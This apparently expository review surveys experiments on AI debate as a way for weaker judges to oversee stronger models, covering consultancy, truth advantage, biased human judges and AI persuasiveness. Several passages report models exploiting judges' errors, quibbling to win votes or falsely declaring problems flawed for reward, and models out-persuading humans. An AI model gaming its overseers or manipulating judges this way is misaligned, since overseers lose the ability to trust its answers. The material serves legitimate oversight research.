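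In other experiments the researchers kept the judge fixed and varied the debaters' skill with a method called quantilization. A quantilized debater picks at random from its best few moves, and the more moves it picks from, the weaker it is. As a lone consultant grew stronger, its answers became less accurate because it was learning to exploit the judge's errors. Accuracy fell by 3 percentage points on ordinary digits and 23 on a version altered to remove simple differences between the digits. With an opponent, accuracy at full strength stayed between 4 points below and 2 points above its level for random play. The opponent prevented most of this loss but added little else, since averaging the judge's guesses over all possible sets of four cells was almost as accurate. Bob followed the critic rule throughout these runs, so they provide no evidence about committing last.

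Some of this carries over to philosophy. On any subject, debaters have no reason to argue well if the debate ends in a tie with the same reward whatever they say. But every image in these experiments had one correct label out of ten, and the judge could learn from those labels. The only uncertainty came from the hidden cells. The drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit is a better comparison for the teletransporter, because revealing the whole picture doesn't settle which animal it is. The debaters in the experiments also couldn't use words, so they couldn't change the meaning of a term during a debate.

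If Bob commits last in a spoken or written debate, he could wait to see which way the judge is leaning and then choose that answer. He might also benefit just from having the last word. When Carro and colleagues had models speak in turn, the judge clearly favored the second speaker in all but one of the pairings.

### A debater who attacks the question

A developer could add a third debater, Carol, who argues that the question is at fault. If 50% of judges vote for her on the teletransporter question, 30% for Alice and 20% for Bob, she earns 0.5, compared with the third that each debater would earn from an even split. The model would then learn to explain what is wrong with the question, and Alice and Bob would have to defend the question.

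Carol would also attack sound questions, because attacking is her only way to earn reward. In the mathematics runs of Kenton and colleagues, critics learned to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. This sometimes won them a few votes but rarely a majority. Models trained without an opponent learned to declare problems flawed, and the judge often rewarded them for wrong answers. A mathematics problem usually has an obvious intended reading that a judge can use. A judge of philosophy would find it much harder to tell Carol's good objections from her quibbles. If she says that teletransporters can't exist, the judge has to decide whether that matters to a thought experiment.

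Adding a third debater also changes the incentives. When only Alice and Bob debate, anything that hurts Bob helps Alice, but if Carol joins, she and Alice can both gain at Bob's expense. A false claim may then survive because only Bob has a reason to challenge it. The mathematical guarantees described earlier are for two players and would not automatically apply to three.

### The case for forced sides

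Assigning sides gives unpopular answers an advocate. In the PhilPapers survey, 75% of philosophers considered capital punishment impermissible and 18% considered it permissible. If the judges had similar opinions, debaters who could choose their side would soon stop defending capital punishment, and the judges would never hear the best case for it. John Stuart Mill made a similar point in *On Liberty*, where he praised the Catholic Church for hearing a devil's advocate before declaring anyone a saint.

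Mill added that people should hear arguments from those who actually believe them. Carro and colleagues found some support for this in AI models, since all four they tested won more often when defending the side they had chosen before the debates. An assigned advocate may therefore make a weaker case than a convinced one. However, the judge was also a model, and it chose the same side of a given question in about 85% of its verdicts, whoever was arguing. If the judge already leaned toward the same sides as the debaters, the debaters would have won more often on their own side even if they had argued both equally well. A separate model that compared individual arguments rated those against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant.

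Assigning sides also makes win rates comparable. If yes wins most debates between equally skilled debaters, a debater who always chooses yes will look better than one who always chooses no. In some of their debates, Carro and colleagues had both models argue each side of every question. This let them attribute OpenAI's o3's win rate of over 70% to the model rather than to a choice of easier sides.

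Without such rules, two models may also drift towards agreement. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, worried that debaters trained to be truthful would state the same position in different, vague terms, so they required each debater to keep to a general stance throughout. This was sensible for their questions, which each had one true and one false answer. In a debate about the teletransporter, the same rule would prevent Alice and Bob from discovering that they agree about everything except the meaning of "survive".

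A developer could keep many of the advantages of assigned sides by making "it depends" one of them. Some debates would set it against "yes" and others against "no", and each answer would get an advocate equally often. Someone would still have to list the answers beforehand, and a view that nobody thought to include would have no advocate.

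## Experiments in which the judge's answer can be checked

Most experiments on debate avoid badly framed questions by offering the judge two answers, exactly one of which is right. The researchers know which, but the judge doesn't. They compare the judge's accuracy after an assigned-side debate with that of similar judges after consultancy or with no help. Nearly all of these experiments are inference-only.

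In the usual form of consultancy, researchers make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who believed every consultant would be right only half the time. This makes consultancy fairly easy for debate to beat, and the comparison with an unaided judge is the harder test.

### A passage the judge cannot read

Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran two early studies in 2022 with QuALITY, the reading test that Guan and Hou later used for training. People who knew a passage wrote one argument for a right answer and one for a wrong answer, with supporting quotes. The judges had much less than the 20 minutes or so they would have needed to read the passage. The arguments did not make them more accurate, and neither did a second round of counterarguments.

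Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* by letting skilled human debaters argue at greater length. The judges saw only the quotes from the passage that the debaters chose to reveal. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy. About half of the errors in consultancy occurred because the consultant withheld the relevant evidence, which is harder to do when an opponent can quote it. Debate no longer helped when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

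Stronger models and better prompting changed that within months. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions from the same test about science-fiction stories. A tool checked every quote against the story and marked the genuine ones for the judge.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
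| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story answered correctly about 93% of the time. When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was most often because the debater with the correct answer had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotes.

Khan and colleagues also had each debater write up to 16 versions of an argument and submit the one that another model found most persuasive. The judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Picking the persuasive arguments didn't require knowing the correct answers, which makes the method attractive for questions without known answers, but measuring the judge's accuracy did. The result may depend on the verified quotes. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a debater with the wrong answer could invent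 a different story in which that answer was right.

### When everyone sees the same material

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compares information gaps with capability gaps between the judge and the debaters across nine tasks. In three tasks, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was usually a weaker model. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

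When a text was hidden from the judge, every judge except the weakest did better after a debate than after consultancy or without help. When nothing was hidden, debate still beat consultancy but had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. On text-only tasks with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 improved somewhat with debate compared with answering alone, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, got worse, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues give most weight to the results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, since Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger debater to learn from.

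One likely reason for the difference is that when the text is hidden from the judge, debaters can show the judge the few sentences that matter. When their only advantage is that they are more capable than the judge, they can offer only reasoning, which the judge has to be able to follow. Even in the hidden-text experiments, judges who could read the text did better than judges who heard a debate about it.

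The number of rounds made no significant difference either. This fits poorly with the theory, because the theorems rely on long exchanges that narrow a dispute to one small step. But these experiments didn't require the debaters to narrow the dispute. They could say what they liked, and the judge decided based on the whole transcript. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) studies this format.

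### Letting the model choose its side

A model in training would normally give the answer it prefers, so forcing it to defend the wrong answer half the time is unrealistic. Kenton and colleagues therefore also studied open consultancy and open debate, in which one debater defends the answer the model would give by itself and an opponent defends the other. They selected the open debates from those they had already run, using the ones in which a debater's assigned side matched the model's own answer.

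In open consultancy, the judge was equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In open debate, the judge sided with a correct model a little less often but was much better at noticing when the model was wrong. These effects can cancel out in overall accuracy. In this table, the model chooses the right answer 84% of the time, which was its actual rate on the text-only tasks with nothing hidden. The judge's behavior is invented but follows the same pattern.

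| | Judge sides with the model when it is right | Judge sides with the model when it is wrong | Judge's accuracy | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy | 90% | 90% | 77% | 0 points |
| Open debate | 80% | 50% | 75% | 30 points |

The truth advantage is the difference between the first two columns. The judge is more accurate under consultancy here, but consultancy rewards the model as much for wrong answers as for right ones, so training on it would not favor right answers. Debate rewards the model less for wrong answers than for right ones.

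When researchers assign sides evenly, the two measures carry the same information, because

truth advantage = 2 × accuracy − 1.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that the usual experiments on debate don't generalize to other ways of supervising models, and proposes measuring how much each method favors telling the truth over deceiving. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, this truth advantage was only 8 points for consultancy, after which the model judge was 54% accurate, compared with 52 points for debate.

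### Five pairs of models

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated why debate only sometimes helps across a capability gap. They compared proposer-critic debate with open consultancy. In both, a model solved a problem and argued for its solution, and a weaker judge said whether the solution was correct. In the debates, a critic based on the same model could agree or disagree with the solution.

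The code problems were 976 programming tasks. The logic problems were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. Automatic tests or comparison with a stored solution showed whether each answer was right.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1 because accuracy can flatter a judge who agrees with everything. F1 combines two proportions. For the verdict "correct", precision is the share of solutions with that verdict that really are correct, and recall is the share of all correct solutions that received it. Then

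F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". If 61 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts them all, its accuracy is 61%. Its F1 is 0.76 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.38.

The last two columns of the table show how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution for themselves.

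| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain in macro-F1 from adding a critic | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
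| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points, so the gains for the three successful pairs range from about 7 to 16 points. They came mainly from catching wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct solutions about as often as before. For training, this is more useful than accepting more correct solutions, because accepting a wrong solution rewards the model for producing it.

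Julian Michael, who led the 2023 study, questioned the measure in a comment on *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), an updated account of the work. Macro-F1 favors judges who give both verdicts about equally often, so debate could score higher just by making the judge less agreeable. Elasky and colleagues calculated that this effect accounts for about 1 point of the 14-point gain on the larger Qwen pair. Plain accuracy also rose by 7.6 points on that pair and by about 11 points on each logic pair.

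Michael's other objection was that a critic who can agree with the proposer isn't an opponent, and that the set-up is closer to an elaborate grading system than a debate. The results support this objection. The critic's opening statement produced the whole gain. When Elasky and colleagues removed all later rebuttals, the judges reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases.

### When a critic is useful

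Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims.

They tested the first condition by comparing the critic's macro-F1 with that of a judge who saw only the solution. The critic scored clearly higher in the three successful pairs, slightly lower in the gpt-oss pair, and 0.7 points higher in the smaller Qwen pair, which is too little to matter. The results did not fit the simpler explanation that debate works because judging is easier than solving. All the stronger models, including those in the pairs where debate failed, were better at judging than at solving. They solved 60–74% of the problems alone and judged 76–91% of solutions correctly. Leike's principle can therefore hold even when the critic has nothing to teach the judge.

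The drop in the last two columns of the table supports the second condition. Once a critic appeared, gpt-oss-20B mostly stopped working through the solution and instead summarized what the two sides had said. In *limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, an honest and a dishonest debater argued before a weaker judge that could verify a few of their claims. As the title indicates, this limited checking could make the judge's supervision worse.

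Five pairs are not enough to establish either condition. Both held in the same three pairs and failed in the same two, so the experiment can't separate their effects or rule out that debate just needs more capable models. In the updated account, the larger Qwen judge's recall was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Some of that gap is probably because cases that fool the critic are harder, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was mostly agreeing with the critic without checking. The judge and critic also belonged to the same model family and may share blind spots.

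On the mathematics problems added in the update, the judge's macro-F1 for the gpt-oss pair was 0.75 after debate and 0.68 after consultancy, in which the proposer defends its work to the judge. It was also 0.75 when the judge saw the solution with no further argument, so debate did better than consultancy only because consultancy made the judge worse.

An earlier study by Elasky and Nakasako, from February 2026, had mostly negative results. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and when both debaters were wrong, judges tended to endorse whatever sounded plausible. The assigned-side experiments exclude this case by ensuring that one of the two answers is correct.

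### As the debaters pull further ahead

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how fast the benefits of debate shrink as the capability gap grows. They used Elo ratings, a measure of relative strength from chess. A player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about 9% of the time.

In one study, each model received one rating for general ability and separate ratings for its skill as overseer and as the model trying to defeat oversight. In debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. This is the result one would hope for, since a more capable debater arguing for a false answer also faces a more capable opponent. Results were similar on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth, BoolQ, the judge's ability made little difference.

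From these trends, Engels and colleagues calculated the chance of successful oversight when the model was 400 points ahead in general ability. It was 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for three other games, such as spotting malicious code. All four rates were lower for stronger systems. The calculation allows oversight to proceed in steps, with each model that passes supervising a slightly stronger one.

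The comparison with the other games probably makes debate look better than it is. Engels and colleagues modeled their debates on those of Kenton and colleagues, in which the judge chooses between two answers, so a judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time. Engels and colleagues also set aside the possibility that some positions are easier to argue for whether or not they are true, which is a serious concern on contested questions.

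### Using these results without an answer key

Michael and colleagues caution that debate might work differently on ethical and political questions. In the 2026 training study described earlier, Kenton and colleagues say much the same about tasks that involve value judgements. Yet people want help with some tasks of this kind. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives a long report on public policy as one example of a task too hard for people to supervise alone.

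The strongest results are the hardest to apply to philosophical disputes, which usually have no hidden passage for debaters to quote. They are more relevant to disputes about evidence. In a debate about quantitative easing, for example, the debaters may have read hundreds of studies that the judge hasn't. A tool that verifies quotes would stop them from inventing findings, but the judge would still have to weigh the studies.

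The choice of questions also limits the results. Khan and colleagues used only questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly and rated as unambiguous, a filter that would have removed every contested question.

Nobody can directly test whether a critic is better than the judge without knowing which answers are right. A developer could insert mistakes into arguments about ethics, such as a misquoted survey or a conclusion that doesn't follow, and see whether the critic finds more of them than the judge. That would show that the critic is good at finding inserted mistakes, but not that it is better at deciding whether sparing a dying patient distress matters more than his right to know. Scoring the critic by its agreement with philosophers would only measure how well it predicts them.

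We can more easily observe whether the judge checks the critic, because the judge's written reasoning is available on any subject. But in philosophy the judge can often check less. Suppose Alice says that a doctor may lie whenever a lie spares a patient distress, and Bob objects that this would let the doctor hide a treatable cancer from a nervous patient. The judge can confirm that Alice's principle has this implication but can't look up whether the implication is bad enough to reject the principle. In this case, most judges would agree that it is.

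One useful test of judges doesn't require an answer key. Suppose 80% of judges say yes after hearing a consultant argue for yes, and 80% of another group say no after hearing one argue for no. Whichever answer is right, one group is correct 80% of the time and the other 20%, for an average of 50%, so the verdicts depend entirely on which side the consultant argued. A developer could run the same comparison on debates by swapping which model defends which answer, and discard any question on which the verdict still favors the same model after the swap. But judges who had made up their minds beforehand would pass this test perfectly, and Michael and colleagues studied only judges with no strong opinion at the start.

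## Human judges with strong prior beliefs

A judge who has already made up her mind can vote the same way whatever the debaters say. She can also accept arguments that suit her view and look for faults in the rest, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. Most people who could judge a contested question have some opinion about it, so results from neutral judges may not carry over to them.

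### Sceptics and believers judge claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose judges for their opinions about COVID-19. They needed claims that divide the public but can still be marked true or false. They started with the 1,504 claims in *Check-COVID* (Wang, Harwood and colleagues, 2023), which were taken from or based on news coverage and which experts had labelled by checking them against scientific journal articles. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o screen the claims, then picked 121 by hand. They wanted claims that would sound plausible whether true or false, that people's existing beliefs might lead them to accept or reject, and whose wording didn't reveal the answer. They left out claims that depended on the date, such as case counts. One chosen claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less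 well than surgical masks.

The researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. Each judge received claims related to the survey questions.

The judge began each session by calling a claim true or false and rating her confidence from 0 to 100. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question either of them. In consultancy, one copy defended an assigned side. The models could cite web pages, including misinformation, but the judge could not look at the pages. At the end she answered again. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind.

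| Judges | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64% | 71% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63% | 56% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62% | 69% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59% | 64% |
| All | Debate | 63% | 70% |
| All | Consultancy | 61% | 60% |

Rahman and colleagues emphasize that debate's advantage over consultancy was largest for mainstream judges, at 15 percentage points. For sceptical judges it was 5 points, which was not statistically significant. But debate improved both groups by 7 points. The advantages differ because consultancy misled the mainstream judges and somewhat helped the sceptical ones, and this difference in consultancy's effect could be due to chance.

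If these verdicts had been used as training rewards, a debater defending the correct side would have received 0.70 on average, compared with 0.63 if the judges had voted before reading the debate. About two thirds of its margin over the 0.5 baseline therefore came from the judges' prior beliefs, and one third from the arguments.

Debate also made the judges' confidence more accurate. Their Brier score, which is lower for better predictions, improved from 0.272 to 0.231. After consultancy, the score worsened from 0.266 to 0.335, mostly because judges became too sure of wrong answers.

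### How strong the beliefs were

The two groups disagreed about the pandemic in general, but before any debate they were almost equally accurate on the specific claims. Someone can distrust vaccines and still know that cloth masks are worse than surgical ones. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than it seems about judges whose beliefs lead them to the wrong answer.

The judges also changed their minds quite easily. When a consultant argued against a judge's first answer, the judge changed it in about 60% of sessions. Consultants who were right persuaded 75% of the judges who had started out wrong, and consultants who were wrong persuaded 51% of those who had started out right. These figures are hard to reconcile with Rahman and colleagues' suggestion that disagreement often triggered resistance. Resistance is clearer among the most confident judges. Debate corrected 62% of wrong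 first answers when the judge's confidence was below 40, but only 33% when it was above 70.

The comparison with consultancy has another weakness. The researchers ran the consultancy sessions first, then invited 51 of the 68 judges back for the debates, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably better. This difference matters less for the change within each debate, although better judges may also learn more from arguments.

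Carro and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by giving each participant only one session. Their topics were scientific developments that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and the imaging of black holes. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate. After consultancy it went from 51% to 49%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73. The debate group happened to start lower, which left it more room to improve, and 58% is not far above guessing.

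These participants' general beliefs did affect their answers. Those who started with a false belief about the topic, for example that nobody has ever photographed a black hole, were right about the specific question only 20% of the time before the debate and 44% of the time after it. That is a large improvement, but such judges would still side with a debater defending the truth less than half the time, so training on their verdicts would push the model towards the false answer.

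### Model judges with assigned beliefs

Human judges are expensive, so Rahman and colleagues also tested whether a model could replace them. They gave GPT-4o a description of each human judge, including age, politics, religion and answers to the COVID-19 survey, and told it to judge as that person. These simulated judges were right 77% of the time after debates, or 79% if the debaters had also read the description. GPT-4o without a description was right 70% of the time, the same as the human judges.

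The models' higher accuracy does not mean that they reproduced the human judges' beliefs. After a debate, a model playing a particular person agreed with that person's verdict 66% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4o did with no description of the person. Two judges with these accuracies would agree about 61% of the time if their mistakes were independent. A developer who used these models to represent sceptics in training would get accurate verdicts on COVID-19, but would have little reason to think that sceptics would give the same verdicts.

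Carro and colleagues got less encouraging results when they assigned beliefs to models. Without an assigned belief, the larger models answered 85–93% of the questions correctly before any debate, probably because the facts were in their training data. When the researchers assigned a false belief, accuracy fell below 20%, and debate did not reliably restore it. After debate, accuracy rose from 4% to 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but fell from 17% to 6% for GPT-5.2. The researchers had instructed the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change their minds if the arguments were good enough. The results may therefore depend on which instruction influenced each model more, a conflict that a person with a false belief does not face.

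Rahman and colleagues extended their work to climate change using claims from Climate-Fever, another fact-checked collection. In the first version of the paper, only models judged these claims. Their accuracy fell sharply when a consultant argued for the wrong answer. Debate gave steadier results, though GPT-4o was sensitive to which debater spoke first. Of the climate claims, 146 were true and 37 false, so a judge who always said "true" would have been right 80% of the time. The revised version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports an overall advantage for debate over consultancy of 4–10%.

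### When the prior belief is that the AI is usually right

A judge with no opinion on the subject may still have an opinion about the model. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied people who knew that an AI system was usually right, as users of a good model would.

Recchia and colleagues began by reanalysing a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk to a model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues thought that cross-examining the model had helped. But Recchia and colleagues found that, on factual exam questions, participants sent fewer messages in conversations that led to correct answers (4.5 on average) than in those that led to incorrect answers (5.6). They suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest.

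This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, without anyone assessing an argument. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 questions out of 100, and the model gets 60% right on any subject. If the person answers those 30 and copies the model on the other 70, they score 30 + 42 = 72. The advantage disappears once the model also gets those 30 right. The reanalysis doesn't prove that participants did this, since harder questions would also lead to longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern was absent on questions about long stories, where participants had little knowledge of their own.

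Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary experiment with 192 people. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. The model answered three-quarters of the questions correctly. Everyone could chat with the model, and half first read an argument for each answer.

The arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy. Participants who read them scored 73% and the others 69%, while copying the model's own answers would have scored 75%. In an analysis that Recchia and colleagues had not planned in advance, the arguments did help on the questions the model got wrong. They made people defer to the model less. Chatting with it typically multiplied participants' odds on its answer by about five, but only by about three if they had read both arguments. Since the model was usually right, deferring less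 gave participants who had read both arguments worse Brier scores.

The main experiment gave people more time, with 106 freelancers each working through 48 questions by reading GPT-4's answer and explanation and then searching the internet for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of research questions from GPT-4 meant to help them check its answer. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. Ten other people who searched without any AI help also scored 73%, and two of them beat all 106 freelancers.

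On average, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. That can be a good reason for more confidence, but it shouldn't raise confidence in wrong answers on average. Suppose participants start out 75% sure, and their searches expose 30% of wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one. Finding nothing should then raise their confidence to 81%. Their confidence would fall to zero on 30% of the wrong answers and rise to 81% on the other 70%, for an average of 57%. The rise Recchia and colleagues observed therefore suggests that people gave too much weight to what they found. Alternatively, web pages may have been misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong.

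### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Rahman and colleagues present their results as support for debate, while Recchia and colleagues found no overall benefit from either kind of help they tested. Differences in study design explain much of this contrast.

| | Rahman and colleagues | Recchia and colleagues, preliminary | Recchia and colleagues, main |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely source of bias | Opinions about COVID-19 | Trust in the model | Trust in the model |
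| Help tested | Three-round debate | One argument for each answer | List of research questions |
| Comparison | Consultant, right half the time | Chat with a model right 75% of the time | Answer right 75% of the time |
| Accuracy with help | 70% | 73% | 73% |
| Accuracy in comparison group | 60% | 69% | 74% |

Judges who always sided with the AI would have scored about 50% in the first study and 75% in the other two. Recchia and colleagues therefore set a much harder test. Nobody in Rahman and colleagues' human study saw GPT-4o's own answer, so we don't know whether debate would have beaten simply trusting the model.

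The judges also received different help. In the preliminary experiment, they read two arguments that did not respond to each other and came without web sources, while in the COVID-19 debates, each model could attack what its opponent had said. Recchia and colleagues note that they did not test debates with several turns and that their results provide little evidence about stronger methods.

The results are more consistent on the effect of an opposing argument. In both studies, hearing the other side protected people from a single misleading source. Mainstream judges who began with the right answer ended with the wrong one in 9% of debates and 23% of consultancies. In the preliminary experiment, the second argument helped when the model was wrong.

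### Correction or persuasion

All of these findings depend on labels for the correct answers. Mainstream judges changed their answers in 24.1% of debates and 38.3% of consultancies, but those rates alone don't show whether the changes were improvements. With the labels, we can see that judges moved from wrong to right in 15.5% of debates and from right to wrong in 8.6%. For consultancy, the figures were 15.4% and 22.9%. The two formats corrected mistakes about equally often, but consultancy caused far more of them.

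Suppose 100 judges hear a debate about whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient. Forty say yes before the debate and 57 say yes after it. Accuracy has risen from 40% to 57% if yes is the right answer, but fallen from 60% to 43% if no is. The votes, confidence ratings and transcripts are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether accuracy rose or fell. Carro and colleagues chose questions with checkable answers partly for this reason, noting that a shift of opinion on a subjective question would not necessarily mean better judgement.

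A developer might instead look for agreement between judges who started on opposite sides, which would show that the verdict doesn't just repeat their prior beliefs. But a misleading argument can also persuade both sides if it exploits a bias they share. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), most judges chose the debater whose case contained a planted cognitive bias. Only 13 of 194 written explanations mentioned any bias. Judges who decided by looking for inconsistencies seemed less susceptible, but there were only eight of them.

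Confirmation bias is hard to identify without an answer key. Recchia and colleagues could criticize their participants' growing confidence because they knew which answers were wrong. Suppose a judge can't fault the argument that a doctor may lie to a patient, but votes against it because she is certain that such a lie is wrong. She may be ignoring a good argument because she dislikes its conclusion, or she may be reasoning legitimately, as Moore did about his pencil.

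## Whether winning an argument shows that it is right

A developer can count a debater's wins without knowing the correct answers. But training on verdicts pushes a model towards correct answers only if the model wins more often when arguing for correct answers than for incorrect ones (a truth advantage).

Suppose a debater wins 80% of its debates whichever answer it defends. Its truth advantage is zero, and the wins show only that it argues better than its opponents. Now suppose it wins 80% of the time when it is right and 50% when it is wrong. If it is right in half of its debates, the chance that it was right in a debate it won is

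0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 62%.

If the debater lost, the chance that the answer it defended was correct is 29%. A single verdict is therefore weak evidence, but training uses many. If the debater defends each of two answers once, the correct answer gets more reward than the incorrect one 40% of the time and less 10% of the time. They tie the other 50% of the time. After 20 debates on each answer, the correct one is ahead about 97% of the time.

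That calculation assumes that the 30-point advantage holds on the question being debated. A truth advantage is usually an average over many questions, and judges may consistently favor the wrong answer on some of them. Suppose two equally good debaters argue about five questions. The correct answer wins 90% of debates on four of them and 15% on the fifth. It wins 75% overall, a truth advantage of 50 points. On the fifth question, however, every further debate makes the model more likely to give the wrong answer, and no one could identify that question without an answer key.

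### Swapping sides

Developers can at least separate a debater's skill from the effect of the side it argues. In a side-swap test, two models debate a question, then swap answers and debate it again. Suppose two different models, Alice and Bob, get these results on the question of the dying patient.

| | Alice wins | Bob wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alice defends yes, Bob defends no | 80% | 20% |
| Alice defends no, Bob defends yes | 60% | 40% |

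Alice wins 70% of the time on average, so she is the better debater. She and her opponent each do 20 points better when defending yes, so yes is easier to defend before these judges. The truth advantage on this question is 20 points if yes is correct and minus 20 if no is correct. The test can therefore measure the size of the advantage but can't determine whether it is positive or negative.

Adding more questions doesn't solve this problem. If ten questions each have a 20-point gap, the average advantage for the true answer could still be 20 points or zero. It is 20 points when the answer that is easier to defend is correct on all ten questions, and zero when it is correct on five. A gap of zero is more informative, because votes that don't depend on which answer a debater defends can't depend on which answer is true.

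In their 2025 debates, Carro and colleagues had the debaters exchange sides. The model judge was 85% consistent, which means debaters did about 70 points better when defending the easier answer than the harder one. The researchers attribute this largely to the judge's prior beliefs, but the figures would be the same if one answer had much better arguments. When the judge heard only a single consultant, its consistency fell to 78%, so its verdict depended more on which answer it heard defended.

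### AI against human persuaders

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) also compared how well AI and people change opinions on contested propositions. The researchers recruited 900 people in the United States for 600 short debates, each with an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. Each participant argued an assigned side of a proposition, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, against another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent knew the participant's age, gender, politics and a few other personal details. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

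When GPT-4 had the personal details, the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than with an ordinary human opponent. Without the details, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The following year, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected a calculation error and withdrew their claim that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the details than without them (*Author Correction*, 2026).

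The participants were debaters themselves, so the experiment measured whether they moved toward the view they had argued against, not whether a neutral judge was persuaded. They tended to become more attached to their assigned side, except when they debated GPT-4 with access to their personal details. In an earlier working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), the same researchers explain that they left out propositions that call for data or research, such as whether human activity is the main cause of climate change. Their results are therefore more relevant to disputes about values than to those about evidence.

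*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares recent models with much stronger human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how much their agreement changed compared with that of people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

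| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

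The debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals themselves and spent about eight hours preparing. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and read what it would have written in their place. None of the human persuaders did reliably better than the AI.

Most of the AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters needed about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

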